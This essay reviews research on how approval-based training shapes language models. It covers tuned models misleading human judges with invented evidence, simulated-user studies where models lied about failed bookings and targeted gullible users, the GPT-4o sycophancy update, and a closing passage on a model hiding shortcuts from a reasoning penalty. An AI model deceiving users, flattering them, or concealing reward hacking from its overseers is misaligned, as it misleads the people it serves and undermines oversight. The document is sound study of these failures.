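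### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, gives a broader account of what post-training does. It proposes that a base model learns to simulate many characters because it has to predict text by and about many people. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. The strictest form of the idea resembles the reweighting formula applied to characters, with each training example making the characters who would have given that answer more probable. Marks and colleagues think this form goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

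On this view, rewarding a model for agreeing that the moon landing took place in 1968 encourages that answer and also favours a character who tells people what they want to hear. That character would probably praise bad poems too, so the view predicts that flattery will spread to subjects the training never covered.

Much of the internal evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on its tuned version as well. Marks and colleagues cite a sycophancy feature that is active when a model reads about people flattering others and that makes the Assistant flatter its user when added to the activations. They also cite work on GPT-4o, where training on narrowly bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, made the model malicious more generally. The feature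 that most strongly controlled this change was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Another group found a direction in the activations that separates the Assistant from other characters and that already existed in the base models.

This is good evidence that post-training reuses what the base model learned, but it may be one-sided. Marks and colleagues point out that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, so current tools may mostly find the features that support their account.

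The main objection is that heavy reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour where there is no character to select, as when networks that start from random weights learn superhuman chess and Go without any human examples. Marks and colleagues accept that much larger post-training runs could do something similar in language models. Their impression is that the account did not become less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they did not measure this. The account is also mainly about character. A model could keep a character from pretraining and still learn new ways to reason, as models did in the experiments with invented string functions and logic circuits.

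One of their own experiments shows that post-training affects more than the Assistant's replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and one it avoids. The post-trained model tended to continue the message with the result that led to the preferred task, while its base model gave the two results about equal probability.

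Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility relevant to approval-based fine-tuning. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn a simple mechanism that switches between characters until one holds the user's attention. None of the characters would need to have that aim, so searching the network for a manipulative character could miss the mechanism.

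## Experiments on misleading human judges

To test whether tuning has made a model's wrong answers more convincing, researchers can show people its answers from before and after tuning and count how many wrong ones they accept. Exam scores and probes for factual knowledge cannot measure this. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran this test with about 150 hours of human judging and found that tuning made wrong answers much more convincing. This is the strongest claimed case of approval reshaping a model, but a later examination of their code has put part of the claim in doubt.

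Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, with special prompts, data or rewards. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF would produce them without anyone intending it, an effect they called "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended"). Much of the later dispute is about whether their training was ordinary.

### Two tasks and three rewards

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four answer options, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

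Both language models had about 7 billion parameters and began with supervised fine-tuning. Llama 2 learned from 531 answers with arguments, taken from an earlier debate experiment, and DeepSeek-Coder learned from 2,148 reference programs. Reinforcement learning then used one of three rewards:

- For QuALITY, a task-specific reward model learned from about 8,500 examples of people's verdicts on answers and arguments.
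- Also for QuALITY, a general reward model learned from about 38,700 votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- For APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests.

Wen and colleagues chose the APPS reward because they had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, their judges mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The two-test reward correlated with the judges' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49). But the reward is still a weak check on correctness rather than a measure of approval, so the programming result is only indirect evidence about preference tuning.

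People then judged the answers to 250 questions in each setting. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For APPS, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. Wen and colleagues had hired more people but dropped those who performed badly or worked carelessly in a practice round. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging. An answer counted as approved if a judge was more than 50% confident it was right.

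### More approval without more accuracy

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness hardly changed:

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS, two easiest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

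After the model was tuned with the task-specific reward, readers choosing between the two options did worse than chance. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each setting, so differences in question difficulty do not affect the comparison.

Error rates rose for 71% of the readers under the task-specific reward, for 76% under the general one, and for 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible judges can't explain the results. The programming result is the least certain (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each of the others) because it rests on only ten people. The judges also didn't try less hard with the tuned model's output. The readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

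Under the task-specific reward, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted (the false positive rate) rose by 24 points. If about half the answers were wrong, that alone should have raised overall approval by 12 points, but approval rose by only 6. The judges therefore probably accepted a smaller share of the right answers than before. If the model's writing had simply improved, that share should have risen too. The estimate is rough, because the false positive rate leaves out questions that only one version of the model got wrong.

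As a control, Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the original rewards. On QuALITY, the judges often said they were unsure, because this reward did not improve the arguments. The control suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the increase in misleading answers.

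### How the wrong answers persuaded people

The judges' written reasons show how the model's arguments had changed. On QuALITY, both versions made up evidence, but the earlier version's inventions were often irrelevant or nonsensical. In one example, the tuned model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented quotations giving precise figures for the benefit to the British and American economies, and the judge cited those figures as a reason to agree. The tuned model also chose real quotations that seemed to support its answer. Its arguments were more consistent, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other.

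On programming tasks, the tuned model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a judge wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the judge's first test. The tuned model also wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made errors harder to find by reading. It made fewer of the mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

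Invented evidence is common in other tuned models too. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve open checkpoints and found that the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. A simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations, such as their number, ranked the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time. But Naboulsi's prediction that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting failed, and the increase could have come from models learning to follow instructions, including requests for citations. The study did not vary the reward, so it can't show that approval was the cause.

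One-sided explanations can mislead people even when no one has optimized them for approval. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which was lowest when the explanation gave arguments both for and against the answer. The judges in the QuALITY experiment saw only an argument in favour.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading programs from the network's activations. They adapted a probe that had worked almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.993) on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. On the RLHF model, the probe did little better than chance. Naboulsi interprets this as a failure to transfer between tasks, which doesn't show that the network lacks an internal signal. There may also have been little to detect, because a small model that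 fails a hard programming problem may have no information that its program is wrong, whereas a sleeper agent switches between two ways of writing code.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to extend the experiment but ended up questioning it. They found two serious problems in the QuALITY code. Their article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, appeared on the blog track of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

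Neither reward model received the story. Each received only the question, the two options and the language model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. Wen and colleagues never discuss this in their paper. An appendix table lists the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, so a reader could easily assume the table is abbreviated.

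The other problem was that the code cut each story to about its first 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage, before the language model saw it. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it rated 86–88% of them insufficient. GPT-4o could answer at least 92% of the questions from the full text, so it was a reasonable judge. A model that answered correctly whenever the shortened story was sufficient and guessed otherwise would score only about 56–57%. The original model scored about 52% before RLHF and 50% after, which is no better than guessing.

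The training left almost no room for correctness to improve, which changes the meaning of the finding that it did not. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time. Even the released checkpoint from before RLHF chose B for 88.5% of questions. Better arguments could still receive a higher reward, so training improved the arguments for answers that had little to do with the story.

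The human results are still valid for these models. People who had the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers after tuning than before. But the missing stories undermine the inference that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect, since few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer.

### What happened when the stories were restored

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it chose an answer. Their prompts also told the reward model which quotations really appeared in the story. During training the reward rose as before, but accuracy now rose with it, from 49% to 72%. (An appendix gives 36% to 70%. A starting score so far below chance suggests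 that many early answers were incomplete or unreadable.)

This is good evidence that a reward model trained on ordinary preferences can improve accuracy when it has the information to judge answers. It doesn't show how convincing the remaining wrong answers were, because Chandna and colleagues used no human judges and did not measure a false positive rate. Suppose accuracy rose from 50% to 72% while the false positive rate rose from 47% to 70%, as it did in the original study. The share of all answers that were wrong but accepted would fall from 23.5% to about 20%, even though wrong answers had become more persuasive.

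Their explanation also conflicts with one of their own results. They write that the two flaws were entirely responsible for the reward hacking, meaning that the reward rose while accuracy fell. But when they restored both flaws and kept their other changes, including the use of Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to produce the original pattern, and the older model or something else in the original set-up must have contributed. Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the other changes, and take the result as a further sign that the original finding is fragile.

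Their definition of reward hacking also excludes some ways a model can mislead people. A model misleads people if its answers win more approval while accuracy stays the same, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues reported. The run with the flaws restored could have had this effect without meeting the definition. Detecting it would require human judges to compare that run's wrong answers with the starting model's.

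The team re-examined only one of the three settings, with repairs, because computing power was limited and each run took about three days on eight high-end processors. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problems, since it had no access to the stories either, but did not test this.

They also found a milder version of the problem in the programming task. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that judges found hard to read. But most of the descriptions were complete, and no one has rerun the experiment with longer limits, so its false positive result has held up better than the QuALITY results. Its reward, however, came from two simple tests, not approval.

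The original authors defended both choices as realistic. They replied that common training software cuts long texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long document. They still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

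The point about limited information is partly right. At 250 words a minute, a person could read only about a fifth of a typical QuALITY passage in three minutes, and real annotators often approve claims they haven't checked. But a hurried judge can still look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. Chandna and colleagues say that in the earlier study Wen cited as a precedent, judges without the full story had other sources of information about it. The defence is weaker for the language model's own input, because judges' lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the model that has to answer the question, even if cutting long texts is common.

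### Annotators and users

Paid annotators usually judge answers to other people's prompts, often with written guidelines, and have no personal stake in the result. Users, by contrast, ask the questions themselves, want particular things to be true, and often rate an answer before they find out whether its advice was good. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in production. But they attribute those cases to users' feedback (the next section covers the best known, OpenAI's GPT-4o update) and doubt that much can be concluded from them about training on annotators' judgements.

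Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed experiments on user feedback, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on conversations that simulated users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Other language models played the users because repeated trials with real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

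Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, the model learned to give it. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, since the user could not see the error. On political questions, it came to agree with even the most extreme opinions. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

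In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users gullible, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the gullible users and to treat the others properly. It told them apart using the description of each user's character, even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. This model did no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which shows that average scores can miss such behaviour completely.

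Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. Adding ordinary safety data to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

These experiments show that the incentive can produce serious manipulation if some users reward it. They can't show how many real users would, and Williams and colleagues describe parts of their simulation as unrealistic. Williams and colleagues also explain that annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it and so can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. This doesn't hold when annotators chat with the model themselves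 and reveal something about who they are.

For this reason, Williams and colleagues treated the QuALITY and APPS results as a conservative estimate of what users' feedback might do. That argument is weaker now that the QuALITY figures seem to depend on missing information. The general reward model doesn't fully fit either category. Its Chatbot Arena votes came from users judging answers to their own prompts, but the model it trained had no information about any individual judge.

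### Claims that stop following the facts

A shopping experiment makes it easier to separate what a model has been told from what it says. In the set-up of Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, an assistant has a table of product features, while the customer sees only the prices and asks about one feature, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. After RLHF for customer satisfaction, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model said much more often that the cheapest product had the feature:

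| What the table said about the feature | Claimed it was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To measure indifference to truth, Liang and colleagues compared the model's claims with its answers to a multiple-choice question about the same feature. The probability p that it gave to the feature being present served as its belief, and y was 1 if it told the customer that the feature was present and 0 if not. Their index is

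1 − |correlation between p and y|

The index is 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. A model that consistently said the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. The model's beliefs remained fairly accurate, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the truth, not less able to identify it.

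That is steering on a large scale, since the model still gave the right information when asked the multiple-choice question. But the facts were in the prompt, so the experiment tests whether the model still used what it had just read, not whether it remembered what it had learned in pretraining. Four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with true statements), became 27 to 58 points more common in the shopping conversations, but only about 8 to 10 points across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant.

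The RLHF models came from an earlier paper by much the same team, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which the approval came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rather than from people. The Llama model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. In a second version of the training, the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before giving feedback.

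Two hundred real people then shopped with one of the two resulting assistants. These are the average results, with ratings out of 5:

| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The customers could hardly tell the assistants apart until they learned what they had bought. Like the control on QuALITY and APPS that used true correctness, this comparison shows that the harm depends on what information the reward is based on. No one in the study shopped with the untrained model, so the figures don't show how much worse RLHF made the model for real customers. The study also used only ten shopping scenarios.

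### Replacing the human judges with AI

No one appears to have repeated the human study of QuALITY with the stories restored. The closest follow-up, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), used AI judges. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on its own preferences with DPO. After two rounds, the judge's approval had risen from 72% to 94% and its false positive rate from 65% to 91%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When the model was instead rewarded for matching the known answer, approval did not inflate and accuracy rose slightly.

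Accuracy was so low because Zhou had suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning, in order to study a model working near the limit of its ability. This matters because approval can exceed accuracy only through wrong answers that judges accept:

approval − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

At 20% accuracy, the gap can be at most 80 points, and it reached about 74. When the model could reason and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was only about 9 points. The QuALITY model also had room for a large gap, because it was missing stories and had to guess. If the same holds for human judges, approval-based fine-tuning is most dangerous on problems that a model can't yet solve, which could include the hardest work that people give a capable model.

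Even under these conditions, the effect appeared in only three of five training runs with a Gemma model. It also depended on how the judge worked. A judge that was only told to recompute the solution accepted 72% of the wrong answers. The rate was about 1% for a judge that had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. Requiring a written answer works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answers are easy to compare, so it would not help much with an essay or personal advice.

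### A new skill or an old one

Whether this training reshaped what the model can do depends on whether its ability to persuade was new. On QuALITY, the starting model already invented evidence and argued for wrong answers, though usually less convincingly. Some of its attempts may have been as convincing as the tuned model's typical answer, in which case training could have made a rare behaviour common, as the ideal formula for tuning allows. Wen and colleagues did not test this, because they compared typical answers from each version and did not look for the starting model's most convincing ones.

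Zhou ran a test close to the missing one, again with an AI judge. A small model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the judge picked one that it approved of. The gap between approval and correctness grew from 20 points with one program to 59 points with 16, without any training. Some of that rise is automatic, since the same judge chose the programs and scored them. Even so, the untrained model was already writing wrong programs that the judge would accept, and selection was enough to find them.

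Other evidence also favours the view that the model already had the skill. Williams and colleagues' training method finds new behaviour only by random sampling, so the model must have produced the harmful replies before training could reinforce them. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) found little sign of new competence in 814 runs that trained models with various graders to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a grader rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorized it for that question but showed almost no such effect on new questions. Training with one strict AI judge made a Llama model refuse to name 98% of the capitals of former states that it had known, but the model named 94% of the refused ones correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

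In those runs, the form of the answers did carry over to new questions. If a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers everywhere. Persuasion depends heavily on form, so a model could learn from approval to sound authoritative on subjects the training never covered, without learning anything about them. However, short factual answers leave little room for argument, and Yue and Vance did not test whether a model can learn to argue better.

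The best candidates for a new skill are writing consistent arguments on QuALITY and writing wrong programs that pass the judges' own tests. Both require many choices to fit together, and the starting model might almost never produce such outputs through ordinary sampling. Earlier experiments with verified rewards showed that reinforcement learning can combine existing abilities into a procedure that coordinates many choices. But writing a program that passes simple tests is also a step towards writing a correct one, so that improvement isn't purely in deceiving people.

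RLHF more likely made the model use an existing skill more often than taught it a new one, but no one has yet tested this by showing human judges the starting model's most convincing wrong answers. There is good evidence that RLHF gives models an incentive to mislead, but the 24-point rise in false positives on QuALITY does not reliably estimate its effect when models and judges have the information they need.

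## Approval signals in production systems

Experiments on small open models can isolate the effect of approval, but developers of the most widely used models also reward correctness, safety and obedience to written rules. They seldom publish how much weight each signal gets. Most evidence of what approval does in these systems comes from one well-documented failure, OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, and from a few later measurements.

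### How much approval goes into current training

The Allen Institute for AI publishes unusually full accounts of its recipes. Ettinger and colleagues report how long the stages of training took for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, and on how many processors. Multiplying the two gives the approximate compute in GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour):

| Stage | Time and processors | GPU-hours |
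|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 9.5 days on 512 GPUs, then 35 days on 1,024 | 977,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36 hours for four parallel runs on 256 GPUs each | 37,000 |
| DPO | up to 18 hours on 64 GPUs | up to 1,200 per run |
| Continued reinforcement learning (Olmo 3.1) | 21 days on 224 GPUs | 113,000 |

A single DPO run therefore used about a thousandth as much compute as main pretraining and about a hundredth as much as the continued reinforcement learning. The team ran DPO at several learning rates, so the whole stage used more compute than one run. The table also leaves out the first round of reinforcement learning, which took about five days. Lambert estimates that developing a post-training recipe can take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs, and the Tülu 3 team ran thousands of experiments and evaluations.

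Human approval plays an even smaller part in Olmo 3 than the compute suggests. Blank and colleagues used 260,000 preference pairs to train the Instruct version. For 125,000 of them, a fixed rule preferred the answer from the larger of two models. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 were synthetic multi-turn conversations. Tülu 3 also took its labels from a model, GPT-4o. DeepSeek's R1 finished training on a mixture of verified and preference rewards.

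Preference tuning also has a different purpose in such a recipe, where pleasing a reader is only part of the aim. Ettinger and colleagues treat it as a way to learn from the contrast between better and worse answers, and found that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than straight after supervised fine-tuning. When they continued reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1, scores on difficult maths and instruction-following tests rose, while the score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model picks the better answer, fell by about five points.

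Training that uses a small share of the compute can still have a large effect on behaviour. DPO more than doubled how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave up correct answers under pressure, and Blank and colleagues found that about 75,000 of the rule-labelled pairs were enough to make the model yield as often.

The largest companies name their training signals but do not say how much of each they use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning on many reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. OpenAI says the weights of these signals shape the result but does not disclose them. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*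 lists human preference data alongside instruction data, tool use and reinforcement learning on reasoning and theorem proving. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate what share of the training signal in these models comes from approval.

Approval can also influence which version of a model a company releases after training. OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how much they use each model. Releasing the candidate that users like best is a form of best-of-N sampling, with whole models in place of answers. A developer could therefore remove approval from the training reward and still select for it when choosing a release.

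### AI feedback as approval at one remove

AI feedback replaces the human judge with a language model, often one that grades answers against written principles. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a recent example. To make Claude less sycophantic about relationships, Anthropic wrote synthetic scenarios based on ways that users had pushed back. Claude produced two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave.

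Approval from an AI judge shares the main weakness of human approval, because the reward still depends on how an answer looks to a reader. In experiments on grade-school maths, a model learned to win an AI judge's approval without becoming more accurate.

Written principles can still change what the judge rewards. A user who insists that the moon landing took place in 1968 may prefer an answer that agrees. A judge model that has learned the correct date and is instructed not to endorse falsehoods should score a correction higher. Principles can also help when the judge cannot establish the facts, such as who was at fault in a user's quarrel with a partner. The judge can still reward an answer that avoids assigning blame based on one person's account. Whether AI feedback increases sycophancy therefore depends on what the judge has learned and on its instructions.

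How much preference training makes a model yield to objections also depends on which models write the answers. Blank and colleagues retrained Olmo 3 on each half of its preference data separately. The half with GPT-4.1's choices produced less than half of the increase in yielding caused by the full data, and the half labelled by the fixed rule produced more than the full data did. GPT-4.1's choices were therefore not the main cause.

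Blank and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's choices had some effect because larger, more capable models tend to yield more and also write the answers that a judge prefers. When they trained on the preferred answers without the rejected ones, yielding rose much less. They recommend pairing answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, for example by letting a judge choose from a large pool. Developers can do this without knowing which examples are harmful.

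### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, the company tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in a single model.

The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

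An example with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless alone could have this effect together. Suppose that the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above agreement with a user's mistake, while the votes score agreement 1.5 points above correction. The total reward is a weighted average of the two. If the model agrees 20% of the time before reinforcement learning, the ideal formula for tuning, with an optimization strength of β = 4, gives these results:

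| Weight on users' votes | Which answer has the higher reward | Agreement after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | correction, by 1 point | 0.5% |
| 25% | correction, by 0.375 points | 5% |
| 50% | agreement, by 0.25 points | 40% |

The combined signal starts to favor agreeing with the mistake when the votes have 40% of the weight. Two changes that each shift 25% of the weight to the votes would look acceptable in separate tests, since the model would still agree with the mistake only 5% of the time. Together they would double its original rate of agreement. Each signal would still score every answer as before, and the model would not have gained or lost an ability.

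OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations, which include tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. Safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and some researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Users in the small trial seemed to like the new model.

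Some expert testers had reservations, mostly about the model's tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions. The trial was a poor check for flattery, because its measures included the same kind of votes that the new reward used. If users tended to reward flattery, flattery would have raised both the training reward and the test result.

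The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to limit the harm. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

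In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also described users' votes as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, but in a longer account a few days later it called the vote-based reward an addition. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the votes in another way, but neither post explains how. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release, and try some models with volunteers first.

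### What one failed update can show

The case shows that a major developer can unintentionally make a widely used model much more sycophantic, and that ordinary tests and users' first impressions can miss the change. It is also a real-world counterpart to the incentive found in simulated-user experiments. The evidence that user feedback caused the shift is weaker. OpenAI wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, but it has not published a comparison between the released model and an otherwise identical one trained without that feedback. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI saw it worsen sycophancy in some conversations but had no evidence of a broad effect.

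One failure also can't show how often such feedback does harm. Companies seldom describe updates that went well, so the number of models trained on users' votes without a visible problem is unknown. People noticed this update's flattery within days, but they might not notice a model that became slightly more agreeable with every release.

OpenAI reported no loss of ability. Its offline tests covered mathematics and coding, so they would probably have shown a large drop. A small loss remains possible because the company did not publish scores from before and after the update. The company also did not report whether the model's wrong answers had become more convincing, which the offline tests would not measure.

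OpenAI changed the system prompt first, and the effect of that change could help show whether the update had steered the model or reshaped it. If the new instruction had made the replies balanced again, the fault would clearly have been in the default behaviour. OpenAI intended the instruction to remove much of the harm, but it replaced the whole model a day later and gave no figures for how well the instruction had worked. The update itself provides little direct evidence either way, but steering is the more likely explanation because flattery requires no new skill and base models already agree with users under some conditions.

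### Sycophancy in ordinary use

Anthropic has since measured sycophancy in real conversations. It randomly sampled 1 million chats with Claude from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used a classifier to find about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another automatic grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

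Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations, but the rate varied widely:

| Type of conversation | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |
| Guidance where the user pushed back | 18% |
| Guidance without pushback | 9% |

Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude sometimes agreed that a partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Users also pushed back more often on this subject, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Anthropic thinks Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral under such pressure.

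These percentages aren't comparable to those from experiments in which a user rejects a correct answer. Most personal questions have no answer key, and the grader assessed how Claude gave advice rather than whether the advice was right. The grader was also a Claude model, Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's staff checked a small part of its work by hand, on conversations that users had agreed to share, but the grader may still miss kinds of flattery common to Claude models.

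Anthropic used the findings to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview with the AI feedback described above. It then tested them on real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Each new model continued one of these conversations as if it had written the earlier replies itself, which makes it harder to change direction. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

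The new scenarios covered only relationships, but the improvement extended to other kinds of guidance. That fits the account of post-training as selecting a character. However, Anthropic warns that many things change between models, and it did not train a version without the new scenarios. The choice of test conversations could also exaggerate the gain. If some were chosen because Opus 4.6 had failed in them, that model would do badly partly because of the selection. The result is encouraging evidence that developers can reduce sycophancy with a judged comparison of answers, but it doesn't measure how much of the reduction came from that comparison.

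The two companies also describe different uses for feedback buttons. Users' votes became part of the reward in the GPT-4o update, whereas the button in the guidance study supplied conversations for testing, and the reward came from a judge with written principles. A user who approves of flattery can directly affect training in the first system, but can only add an example for the researchers to examine in the second.

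Figures on sycophantic replies do not measure how the replies affect people. Blank and colleagues cite a 2026 *Science* article by Cheng and colleagues, whose title states that sycophantic AI "decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence". They also cite a 2026 paper in which Chandra and colleagues argue that sycophantic chatbots can draw even an ideally rational user into a spiral of false belief. Anthropic cites a UK AI Security Institute study in which people were very likely to follow AI guidance, whether the stakes were low or high. Anthropic could not tell from its own transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind. About 22% of the users mentioned having sought help elsewhere, and some said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, so a flattering answer may be the only advice they get.

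### A penalty on visible reasoning

Approval, like any training signal, can act only on what the overseer sees. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe another example of this limit, a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly. The penalty was not human approval, and the run did not teach the model to please anyone.

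Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives measurements from a small training run that was not part of any production model, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main ones in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, open talk of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of associated words, fell by 61%, but features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

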